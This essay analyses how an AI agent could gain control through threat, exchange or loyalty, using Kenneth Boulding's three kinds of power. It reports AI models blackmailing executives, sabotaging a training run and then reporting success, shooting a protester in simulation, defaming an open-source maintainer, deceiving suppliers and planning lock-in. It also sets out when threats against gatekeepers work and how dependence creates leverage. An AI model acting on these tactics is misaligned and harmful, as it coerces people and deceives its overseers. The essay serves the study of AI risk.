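# Threat, exchange and integrative power: Boulding's three kinds of power as routes by which an AI could gain control

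## Boulding's idea of power and its three kinds

Kenneth Boulding (1910–1993) was an English-born economist who held that people get others to do what they want by threatening them, by offering them something in return, or by drawing on loyalty, respect or love. He called these threat power, exchange power and integrative power, and set them out most fully in his book *Three Faces of Power* (1989). Boulding wrote about people, firms, churches and states, but his division is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that came to control something people now control would often need people to act for it, and each kind of power is a way of getting them to do so.

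### From three systems to three powers

Boulding, a plumber's son, grew up in central Liverpool. He won a scholarship to study chemistry at Oxford, but switched to economics after a year. Scott (2022), in *Kenneth Boulding*, traces his lifelong pacifism to the First World War, and above all to an uncle who came home traumatised from the trenches. In 1931 Boulding joined the Quakers, a Christian society many of whose members reject all war. During the Second World War he worked for the League of Nations at Princeton. When a supervisor told him he would lose his job if he published a pamphlet called *A Call to Disarm*, he published it and resigned.

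He still rose to the top of his profession. He won the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's prize for economists under forty, in 1949, and became the association's president in 1968. At the University of Michigan, he helped to start the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1957 and a research centre on conflict resolution in 1959. Kerman, in *Kenneth Boulding and the Peace Research Movement*, treats these two foundings as the start of peace research, which studies war and its prevention with the methods of the social sciences.

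The three kinds of power began in the early 1960s as three kinds of social system (threat, exchange and integrative), each a way for people's actions to fit together. The scheme took some years to settle. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), as Scott reads it, Boulding worked mainly with fear, where people give things up because somebody coerces them, and love, where they give freely. HET Website's *Major works of Kenneth E. Boulding* lists a paper on threat systems in 1963 and one on technology and the integrative system in 1967. By his presidential address of December 1968, he had all three systems in place and treated exchange, the part economists already understood, as only one of them.

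In *Three Faces of Power*, Boulding shifted his focus from systems, which describe how a whole society holds together, to powers, which belong to someone who can use them well or badly or choose another kind. The book never became a classic. Gleditsch, in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power*, counted about 800 citations by July 2017, against more than 2,500 for *Conflict and Defense*. He admires the book and says it shaped his own research on civil war and democratisation, but he finds its examples selective and thinks it pays little attention to systematic evidence. His mixed verdict seems fair, because the book's way of sorting cases can be useful even where Boulding's claims about history remain untested.

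### Power as the ability to get what one wants

In his 1989 book, Boulding defines power in general as "the ability to get what we want" (quoted in Alshamy and Coyne 2023, *Kenneth Boulding*). This definition is very broad, covering baking a loaf as well as winning an election. Gleditsch lists several things it leaves open. What people want depends on their preferences, and something must have shaped those. Social norms stop people from doing many things they physically could. Most outcomes result from the choices of many people and organisations, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

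In *Perspectives on Violence*, Boulding (1983) makes the definition more exact by picturing every state of the world laid out on a mountainside, where going uphill means becoming better off. A fence across the slope, which he calls the possibility boundary, separates the states a person can achieve from those they cannot. The perfectly rational person of economic theory walks along the fence to its highest point and is content to stop there. Invention and better technology push the fence outwards. A more suspicious person imagines an enemy on the far side, pushing the fence back down the hill.

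Boulding was describing economic choice in that passage, but the same image can describe power. A person gains power when the fence moves to include states they prefer to the ones they could reach before. *Integrative Power* (2013), a note on Boulding for the French peace-resources site Irénées, describes conflict in a similar way. A conflict drags on when one party pushes the boundary towards the other and the other pushes it back.

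The position of the fence around what a person can reach depends partly on what other people do. A locked room is out of reach for someone without a key, unless the keyholder will open it on request. The keyholder might do so out of fear, for money or out of friendship. The fence is in the same place in all three cases, so its position does not show the keyholder's motive. Formal measures that score an agent by the outcomes it can reach do not distinguish these motives either. Boulding needed a further distinction to separate the cases.

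### The three formulas

Boulding distinguished the three kinds of power by what one party might say to another. Alshamy and Coyne quote the sentences from his 1989 book. The sentence for threat power is "You do something I want, or I will do something you do not want". For exchange power, it is "You do something I want and I will do something you want". For integrative power, it is "You do something for me because you love me".

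In all three formulas, A asks B to do something, and the formulas differ only in B's reason for complying. A threat gives B something to lose by refusing. An offer gives B something to gain by agreeing, and an exchange takes place only if B could have refused the offer and accepts it. In the third formula, A doesn't commit to doing anything, and B complies because of how B already regards A or how B regards themselves.

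Love is the plainest example of such a reason. Alshamy and Coyne add respect, pride, guilt and shame, and the last two show that integrative power is not always kind. Gleditsch adds identification with a person or group, and legitimacy, which means that the people affected accept someone's right to hold a position or make a demand. A soldier who dislikes an officer but obeys because officers are entitled to give orders is responding to integrative power. Boulding calls this third category "a looser concept, harder to define" in *The World as a Total System* (1985), excerpted on the blog Archive Reading Room (2022). He also extends it to the opposites of these feelings, such as enmity and the breakdown of community.

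Boulding also called threat power the stick, exchange power the carrot and integrative power the hug, and he ranked the hug highest. The carrot can be read as the market, but Lloyd, in *Boulding's Global-Socialist Theory of Philanthropy*, advises against reading the stick as government. Boulding thought that democratic states contained a fair amount of benevolence, and he saw the stick in closed-minded religious groups as well as in dictatorships.

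### A second way of sorting power

Boulding also classified power by its results. Destructive power removes things people value, productive power creates them, and integrative power, in this second sense, builds the solidarity that lets people act together. Boulding often paired destruction with threat and production with exchange, but Gleditsch notes that the two lists match imperfectly. The names also vary. Lloyd finds "threat power, economic power, and integrative power" on one page of the 1989 book and "destructive power, productive power, and integrative power" on another, while the chapter titles of Boulding's *Three Faces of Power* use destructive, economic and integrative power. Beyond Intractability's *Reprise*, which presents a later "power strategy mix" built on Boulding, merges the lists, treating destructive force and coercive power as one thing.

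The lists don't fully match, first of all because people can destroy and produce without dealing with anybody. Alshamy and Coyne repeat two of Boulding's examples. Felling a tree takes destructive power but involves no threat, since nobody can bribe a tree or talk it into falling over. A potter can't threaten clay into becoming a pot, and uses productive power without making an exchange. The formulas apply only when B can understand a demand and decide how to respond.

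Among people, too, the expected pairings often don't hold. Taxes rest largely on threat, but they help produce public goods, which Boulding held governments could not provide without that threat. Smokers buy cigarettes in an ordinary exchange, but in *Perspectives on Violence* he grants that one might well count the tobacco industry as a source of harm, since its sales lead to cancer as surely as an assassin's work leads to death. He adds that most people would still put the two in very different moral categories, because the tobacco companies would be delighted to learn that smoking was harmless. Integrative power can also serve destruction. He thought military culture owes much of its hold to courage, self-sacrifice and a sense of community.

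Whether a use of power was productive or destructive can also depend on who judges the result. Boulding pointed out that one person's good may be another's bad: the victim's friends regard the assassin's bullet as a bad, and the assassin presumably regards it as a good. Whether A threatened B, however, depends only on what A communicated to B and what B wanted to avoid.

The first classification is more useful for studying how an AI system could gain control, because it identifies how the system gets a person to cooperate. If a system extorts a password from a hospital administrator and then runs the hospital better than before, the outcome may be productive, but the system gained access by threat.

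### The triangle

Boulding thought that all actual institutions and relationships mix the three kinds of power. He illustrated this with what he called the social triangle, whose corners stand for 100 per cent threat, 100 per cent exchange and 100 per cent integration. Each point inside the triangle represents a mix of the three, with shares that add up to 100 per cent. The shares are equal at the centre, and one of them is zero along each side. In the 1985 book he puts police, armed forces, bandits and taxes towards the threat corner, corporations, banks, stock markets and auctions towards exchange, and monasteries, communes, churches and families towards integration.

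These classifications are a matter of degree, since an institution or relationship can involve more than one kind of power. An army relies mainly on threat, but it also buys its food and equipment and depends on soldiers and citizens who accept its leaders. A shop relies on exchange, but exchange presupposes property, which the law protects by threatening thieves with punishment. Scott gives the example of a donation to a church, which looks like a free gift but may be partly motivated by fear of damnation. Alshamy and Coyne observe that even friendship involves some exchange, since friends may drift apart when affection is one-sided.

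Fontaine (2010), in *Stabilizing American Society*, describes the triangle as the culmination of Boulding's long effort to unite the social sciences. Boulding blamed the troubles of American society on a bad mixture of the three elements, and he hoped that social science would help policy makers find the right one. To do that, they would need some way to measure each element's share, but Boulding offered very little help with this and conceded that integrative power in particular is hard to quantify.

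Boulding suggested one way to estimate the role of threat, using his own income tax. He wrote that the part he paid out of threat was roughly the difference between his tax bill and what he would have given if the government had relied on voluntary contributions. If someone pays $10,000 and would have given $1,000 unasked, threat accounts for $9,000. Comparing what people do with what they would do if one kind of power were absent is a sound idea, but it relies on the answer to a hypothetical question and assumes that the effects of the different kinds add up. They may not, because some taxpayers give willingly only if they know that the law makes their neighbours pay too, so their willingness depends on the threat against others.

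### An AI agent and a guarded door

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may run other software, send messages, make payments or direct other agents without a person approving each step. Boulding's formulas refer to what A wants, but they can apply to an agent whether or not a program can want anything. The agent only has to select actions that tend to bring about some outcome, because B's reasons for complying do not depend on what A feels.

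Control is the ability to decide what happens, including what others do, in a domain such as a country's power grid or a single building. An agent gains control when it acquires that ability over something people used to decide, whether or not they meant to hand it over. Its route is the kind of power it uses to do so. An agent could also get a result by physical force, for instance by disabling an electronic lock, without needing anyone to decide anything. Like the felling of the tree, this lies outside the three formulas.

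A simple example helps to compare the routes. An AI agent needs to enter a data centre, a building full of the computers that such systems run on, to achieve its goal. A guard controls the door. Opening it would leave the guard 4 units worse off by their own judgement, perhaps because of the risk of losing the job and the trouble that would follow. Keeping it shut would leave the guard no worse off. If the agent merely asks, and the guard has no other reason to agree, the guard gets −4 by opening the door and 0 by refusing, so the door stays shut.

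The agent can try to change this in three ways. It can threaten to release the guard's private correspondence unless the guard opens the door. It can offer a payment. Or it can appeal to loyalty, perhaps by citing the months it has helped the guard through night shifts or the team they both serve. The guard would lose the same 4 units by opening the door in each case, but the agent needs something different beforehand: a way to hurt the guard, something the guard wants, or the guard's regard.

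## Threat power: "do this or else"

In *Perspectives on Violence*, twenty years after his paper on threat systems, Boulding states the threat formula in almost the same words as in *Three Faces of Power*. The formula needs both a demand and a warning of harm to distinguish a threat from a request or from an attack made without any demand.

A threat doesn't require ill will. Boulding uses "malevolence" for cases where A feels better off because B is worse off, and he thinks a bandit may be selfish without being malevolent towards a victim. An AI agent could also make threats without feeling hostile.

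Boulding calls the bandit's offer of "your money or your life" a fraudulent exchange. The victim gives up something good, while the bandit only refrains from doing harm, which is very different from doing good. The victim pays only to keep a life they already had. In an ordinary purchase, either side can refuse and be no worse off, so the sale happens only if both expect to gain.

Boulding adds that the bandit's bargain is negative-sum, meaning the two parties together end up worse off. This is often true, but it doesn't follow from his definition. If the agent gains 100 units by getting into the data centre and the guard loses 4, the total goes up, assuming their units can be compared at all. A more reliable mark of a threat is that it leaves the victim worse off than if the other party had never appeared.

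### Threat and force

In *Social Power*, the political scientist Rummel distinguishes threat from force by whether the result depends on the other person's will. Getting someone to hand over a wallet is social power, because the victim decides to do it, whereas knocking the victim unconscious and taking the wallet is force. Rummel describes coercion as a choice between two things the person doesn't want, but he insists that it is still a choice, which makes it unpredictable. A hard enough blow will immobilise anybody, but a prisoner of war may refuse to give up military secrets even when his captors threaten to shoot him.

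*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put AI models in control of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. Three newer models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone. Shooting the protester is force rather than a threat, because it clears the doorway whether or not the protester gives in. If the robot had pointed the gun and ordered the protester to move, that would have been a threat, and the protester could have stayed put.

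Force and threats can also occur together. In Rummel's example, a torturer hurts a spy and then threatens to continue. Hurting the spy is force, but the spy gives up the information to avoid more pain.

Threats may be easier than force for an AI system without a body, since a threat requires only a message and something to back it up.

### When a threat works

Boulding suggests that a victim who thinks like an economist will weigh the loss from submitting against the probable loss from the threat being carried out. If *c* is the loss from complying, *H* the threatened harm and *p* the chance that it follows a refusal, the victim complies when *c* is less than *p* × *H*.

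Suppose the guard would count the release of the private correspondence as a loss of 10 units, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent will carry out its threat. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. Opening the door means a loss of only 4, so the guard opens it.

By complying, the guard ends up 1 unit better off than by refusing, but 4 units worse off than if the agent had never got in touch. The agent created the worse option, which is the fraud Boulding describes. Even a guard who refuses is worse off than before, because the letters may now come out.

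The threat works only if the guard believes that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it. A guard who thinks the agent may release the letters anyway has less reason to open the door.

| What the guard believes | Expected result of opening | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of release after refusing, none after opening | −4 | −5 | Opens |
| 30% chance of release after refusing, none after opening | −4 | −3 | Refuses |
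| 50% chance of release after refusing, 20% after opening | −6 | −5 | Refuses |

This is why credibility, the victim's belief that the threat is real, matters. Rummel points out that a frail boy with a toy gun doesn't force anyone to choose, and that children soon ignore a parent who never follows through. In Boulding's account, a threat also loses credibility when carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Once the guard has refused, releasing the letters won't open the door, and it may lead investigators to the agent. The guard may realize this and call the bluff. Rummel lists ways around the problem, such as making a commitment that can't be taken back or building a reputation for carrying out threats.

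Boulding thought that people are more likely to submit to a threat, or to reach some accommodation, when they know exactly what the other side wants and what will happen otherwise. Specific threats also leave room for bargaining, as when a defendant pleads guilty to a lesser charge. He blamed much of the violence between states on threats that specified neither what would trigger a response nor what the response would be. By this reasoning, an agent that states its demand, the deadline and the consequence of refusal has a better chance of success than one that hints at trouble.

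### Four responses

Boulding lists four responses to a threat, of which he thought submission was probably the most common. Taxpayers pay, drivers pull over when a police car flashes its lights, and students write term papers to avoid failing. But he adds that a threat can keep working over time only if the people under it grant the threatener some legitimacy. The police have this legitimacy, but a bandit does not, and his victims may band together and hunt him down.

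Defiance means refusing the demand and accepting the risk of punishment. It becomes likely when submitting would mean giving up too much or when the threat seems empty. The threatener must then decide whether to carry out the threat, and one who does nothing usually loses credibility. Boulding notes an exception, in which the victim assumes the punishment has only been postponed and becomes more afraid.

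The third response is to make the threat smaller, usually by fleeing. Boulding suspected that flight explains a good deal of human migration. He reasoned that harm, like goods, takes more resources to deliver over a longer distance, so a threat weakens as its target moves away. City walls and castles also make harm harder to deliver, but they protect people only until weapons improve, as when a baron's castle that could withstand arrows faced a reasonably efficient cannon.

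The last response is counterthreat, "if you hurt me, I will hurt you." Between states, this is called deterrence. Boulding accepted that deterrence can keep the peace for a while, and in 1983 he said it had done so for thirty years between the United States and the Soviet Union. But he argued that it could not last for ever. If there were no chance of deterrence breaking down, nobody would believe the threats and they would stop deterring. He concluded that there must be some chance of a breakdown, and that given enough time one will happen.

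If deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. We can therefore infer little about the long run from thirty years without a breakdown. Rapoport makes the same point in *Threat, Trade, and Love*, a response to Boulding's scheme, with the example of a man who falls off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that he is doing fine so far.

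Still, Boulding was right that deterrence carries a standing risk, but he didn't show that it is certain to fail. First, the chance of retaliation if someone attacks is what deters them, and it can be close to 100 per cent while the chance of anyone attacking stays tiny. Credibility alone therefore isn't enough to estimate how likely a breakdown is. Second, his arithmetic assumes that the yearly risk never falls towards zero. If the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every year, deterrence would have about a 98 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Boulding also argued from history that such systems have seldom lasted more than a decade or so, but he generalised without giving a count of cases.

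### What an AI could threaten with

Secrets are the most obvious means. An agent that reads somebody's email may learn things that person wants to hide, and can release them in one message. Boulding's flight is little help, because a digital file is easy to send and reaches the victim's family and employer wherever they are. The guard can still weaken the threat by telling the employer about the letters first. If that cuts the harm of a release from 10 units to 6, the expected harm of refusing is 3 units, and the guard keeps the door shut.

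Any agent with permission to change important software or records can sabotage them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested this in a fictional AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to a training run and been overruled. It interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one, it swapped a file so that the run finished normally but changed nothing in the model, then reported success. This was not a threat, since the agent made no demand, but an agent with the same access could have announced what it was able to do and asked for something. Backups and narrow permissions protect against such threats by limiting in advance the damage an agent can do.

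An agent could also threaten to withdraw a service that people have come to rely on, such as scheduling operations in a hospital or balancing a power grid. This is a threat if the service would have continued had the agent said nothing, because "do this or I stop" then leaves people worse off than before, even though it looks more like a supplier's ordinary right to stop supplying. Flight here means switching to another system, which may take months. Rummel holds that coercion depends on barriers that keep people from escaping, and an organisation that no longer knows how to do the work itself has created such a barrier.

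People would usually counter an agent's threat by threatening to shut it down. To carry this out, they would have to find every running copy, and the threat deters only an agent whose goals shutdown would hinder. It may also provoke the kind of threat it is meant to prevent, as the best-known experiments on AI blackmail start with people planning to turn a model off.

### The blackmail experiments

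In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published stress tests under the name "agentic misalignment". According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave models from several developers control of an email account in a simulated company. In the most discussed scenario, the model faced shutdown and could try to prevent it by threatening to expose an extramarital affair. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, by xplorer1, summarises Anthropic's results, reporting that Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive at rates of 80 to 96 per cent.

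xplorer1 then ran the scenario on seven smaller models and found that the model family mattered more than size. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28 per cent of runs and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in only 3 per cent, while three models never did. Instructions mattered as well. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, two small models reached 61 to 68 per cent under more permissive instructions. Microsoft's Phi-4 considered using its leverage in 56 per cent of its responses under those instructions, but went through with it only once.

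These experiments tested whether a model would make a threat. The executive was a character in the scenario, so the experiments didn't test whether a person would give in. They therefore provide evidence about an agent's willingness to use threat power, but very little about how much control it could gain that way.

The main objection is that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic itself called them contrived and extremely unlikely, as the software developer Scott Shambaugh recalls in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). This is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast of what models do at work, but a weaker reason to dismiss the finding that several companies' models would choose blackmail under pressure despite their safety training.

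Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. It concludes that earlier models' blackmail came largely from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later training had failed to discourage it. Most of the later safety training had used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. On X, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*.

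Anthropic tried to reduce this misconduct through further training. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Since these conversations looked nothing like the test, the model seems to have learned something more general than how to pass it.

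However, Anthropic withheld the full results of an expanded version of these tests from the system card for Haiku 4.5, the document it published with the model. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said it recognised the scenarios as tests, and that the company didn't trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency. A perfect score that begins with this model is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. The company says its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic action by a model acting on its own.

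Other 2026 tests show that the risk doesn't depend on a model having its own reasons to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so their results don't show how common this behavior is.

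### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent put pressure on a real person. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Maintainers decide which changes go into the software, so he was a gatekeeper much like the guard. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent responded by publishing a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had researched his past contributions and personal information for the post, but it also invented some of the details.

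The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model wide permissions on a computer and leave it to work. Its operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, and says they gave the agent only short replies, such as telling it to respond however it wanted. A file describing the agent's personality included the label "programming god" and an instruction not to stand down, but none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

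The attack is well documented, since the posts and code requests were public and the AI Incident Database lists the case. It is less certain how far the agent acted alone. The Shamblog analyses activity records in which the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack 8 hours in, which fits a program better than a person. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. These are one careful person's estimates, and the operator's account remains unverified.

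Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. It only partly fits Boulding's definition, because the agent did the harm first and never offered to take the post down if Shambaugh accepted the code. It is closer to Rummel's torturer, with the possibility of more attacks implied but not stated. The post also appealed to fairness and tried to shame him, which belongs with integrative power. The clearest threat may have been to other maintainers, who could now see what might happen if they rejected an agent's code.

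Shambaugh chose defiance. He spent hours that day drafting his own account, and he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, which made him harder to target. A counterthreat would have been difficult because he didn't know who ran the agent and no company could switch it off. The agent later apologised. But about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took its side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, so the damage to his reputation was real.

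Shambaugh thinks the next targets will be less prepared, and asks what an agent could have made him do if it had found a real secret. The threat calculation supports his worry. A volunteer loses very little by accepting a piece of code, far less than the guard loses by opening the door. When *c* is small, even a doubtful threat of modest harm can be enough.

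## Exchange power: "do this and I will give you that"

Exchange power gets someone to act by offering something they want in return. An agent with no hold over the guard can still use this power if it has something the guard values.

Exchange is also impersonal. Rapoport observes that who you are matters very little in a well-run exchange system, where shops, hotels and airlines serve strangers as long as the payment goes through. An AI agent with a working payment card can use the same system, since most online sellers have no reason to ask who or what is buying.

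### Why both sides gain

Boulding argues that even when a sale looks like a swap of equal values, both sides feel better off, "at the time at least", because either could have vetoed it. People turn down a vast number of possible exchanges because they would rather keep what they have.

Boulding acknowledged that people may later regret an exchange, that one side may deceive the other, and that there may be some coercion. He considered these problems secondary, but they could matter more when one side is an AI agent. His argument relies on each side's own judgement of the deal, and an agent that knows much more than its customer can influence that judgement.

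The veto also protects only the people who take part in the exchange. A guard who accepts money to open the door of a data centre may gain, while the owner, who had no say in the deal, loses far more. Boulding accepted that some people are likely to end up worse off even when economic activity benefits people overall.

### The guard's price

The guard loses 4 units by opening the door. If the agent offers a payment worth 5, the guard gets 5 − 4 = 1 by opening and 0 by refusing, so the guard opens the door and ends up 1 unit better off than if the agent had never got in touch. The threat in the previous example also got the door opened, but it left the guard 4 units worse off.

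The offer works only if the guard expects to receive the money. If the guard thinks the chance of payment is *p*, opening the door is worth 5*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* is above 80 per cent. The agent could pay in advance, but then the guard might keep the money and leave the door shut. They could solve this by splitting the payment in two or leaving the money with somebody they both trust.

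The veto doesn't guarantee a fair price either. If access is worth 100 units to the agent, any price between 4 and 100 leaves both of them better off. At a price of 5, the agent gets 95 of the 96 units they gain in total. A guard who knew what access was worth to the agent could hold out for more, so the agent has a reason to hide that value.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when they get a worse deal. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the negotiating. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other rounds, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented some people, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was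 about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The participants didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. These were colleagues trading small items, so the experiment is weak evidence about markets where people have more at stake. Still, people are unlikely to use their veto against a disadvantage they can't see.

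The participants had also handed their veto to the agents, which closed deals without checking with anyone. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### What promises and threats cost

The payment costs the agent 5 units if the guard opens the door and nothing if the guard refuses. With a threat it is the other way round, because the agent has to release the letters only if the guard refuses.

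The economist Thomas Schelling described this asymmetry in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the political scientist David Baldwin worked out its consequences in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). Let *q* be the chance that a person complies, *r* the agent's cost of giving the reward, and *k* its cost of carrying out the punishment. The expected cost of a promise is *q* × *r*, and the expected cost of a threat is (1 − *q*) × *k*. The table shows the total expected costs for an agent dealing with a million people when *r* and *k* are both 5.

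| Share of people who comply | Total cost of promises | Total cost of threats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 4,500,000 |
| 50% | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 99% | 4,950,000 | 50,000 |

Baldwin argues that governments enforce laws with threats because most people would obey anyway, so punishing the few who don't costs much less than rewarding the many who do. He also suggests that someone who is unsure of success will tend to make a promise smaller but a threat bigger, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, however big it is. By this reasoning, an agent dealing with millions of people would spend less by using promises while most of them refused and threats once nearly all of them complied.

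However, a reward can cost an AI agent much less than it is worth to the recipient. A piece of software or advice worth 5 units to a user might cost the agent 0.01 units in computing. Rewarding 990,000 people would then cost 9,900 units, less than the 50,000 it would cost to punish the 10,000 who refused. An agent that pays in digital services could therefore afford to promise rewards to far more people than someone paying cash could.

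Threats also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Baldwin notes that they provoke resistance and make people less willing to cooperate in future, while rewards make them more willing. If an agent threatened a million people, many would go to the police. And if all million refused together, the agent would have to carry out a million punishments or lose its credibility.

Baldwin adds that successful threats are hard to observe because the punishment is never carried out. Someone who checked only an agent's payments and the harm it had done would find its successful promises but miss its successful threats.

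### How welcome trades can lead to control

A single payment gets the agent one thing it wants. For lasting control by exchange, it would need people to keep wanting what it supplies and to have nowhere else to get it. The sociologist Richard Emerson wrote in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A provides and falls when B can get it elsewhere.

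Boulding (1986) argues in *Peace, Justice, Freedom, and Competence* that people who have alternatives are less subject to others' power. Employers have less power over workers who can find another job, governments over citizens who can emigrate, and churches over members who can join a different one.

Suppose a hospital's own staff schedule its operations, and their work is worth 8 units a year to the hospital after costs. An AI agent offers to do the job in a way that is worth 10. The hospital gains 2 units by switching, and would lose only those 2 if the service stopped the next day. A few years later, the schedulers have left and nobody remembers how the old system worked, so doing without the agent is now worth only 1 unit. The hospital would now lose 9 units if the agent stopped, even though the service hasn't changed. The agent could demand anything that leaves the hospital less than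 9 units worse off, such as a higher fee or access to patient records, and the hospital would do better to agree.

Other hospitals' decisions make this worse, because each hospital that switches takes business away from rival suppliers. If those suppliers close, every hospital has fewer alternatives. No hospital can prevent this alone, since it can veto only its own contract. An agent could therefore gain control of scheduling across a region through trades that every hospital welcomed at the time. If the same thing happened in many industries, people could have less influence over the economy as a whole.

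Boulding also thought that markets tend to concentrate wealth, because richer people find it easier to save. He mentions inheritance taxes among the things that counteract this, but governments collect those when an owner dies, and an AI agent need not die. For now, an agent's money legally belongs to a person or company, which limits what the agent can accumulate for itself as long as the owner pays attention.

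In at least one test, an AI model has deliberately tried to create dependence. In Vending-Bench, a test run by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, models manage a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan shows that a model can come up with this strategy by itself, but not that the strategy would work on a human competitor.

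### When an agent says it will stop

Dependence can make it hard to tell an exchange from a threat. Suppose the agent has been doing the guard's paperwork for a year, which is worth 6 units to the guard, and now says it will stop unless the guard opens the door. Whether this is an exchange or a threat depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the guard's options with.

| Baseline | Result of opening | Result of refusing | Looks like |
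|---|---|---|---|
| The help continues, as the guard expected | −4 | −6 | A threat |
| The guard has no help | +2 | 0 | An exchange |

In both rows, the guard is 2 units better off opening the door than refusing. The guard will therefore open it whichever baseline we use, so we can't tell from that choice which kind of power the agent used.

Baldwin's baseline is what the person expected when the other party tried to influence them, so withholding a reward counts as a punishment only if the person was already expecting it. In his example, a boss says there will be no bonus tomorrow without hard work today. This is a threat if the boss says it just before the usual Christmas bonuses, when the workers are counting on the money, but an offer of something extra if the boss says it just after. By this test the agent is threatening the guard, who expected the help to continue. Baldwin also saw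 that one kind of power could prepare the way for another: "Today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat".

An agent can get around this test by managing people's expectations. If it reminded the guard every month that the help might end, it could later make the same demand and describe it as an offer.

Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never appeared. This one is harder to manipulate, but someone has to estimate it. The guard would have had no help with the paperwork, so the agent's demand looks like an exchange. The hospital, however, would still have its own schedulers, worth 8 units. If the agent leaves now, the hospital will have only 1 unit, 7 fewer than if it had never dealt with the agent. A demand backed by withdrawal is therefore a threat by this baseline as well as by Baldwin's. The choice between these two baselines matters much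 less when dependence has destroyed people's alternatives.

### How well AI agents do business

So far, AI agents have struggled to earn money honestly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. At first the shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic then gave it newer models and better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting them, after which the shop rarely had a losing week. But Claudius remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered a staff member a security job without the authority to do so, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

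Newer models do well in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models start with $500, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But some of the money came from the kind of deceit that Boulding treated as secondary. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Models have also broken deals with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

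A model may also behave differently when it suspects that the business isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth on this benchmark, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from the paper describing the test and suspected that the companies it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

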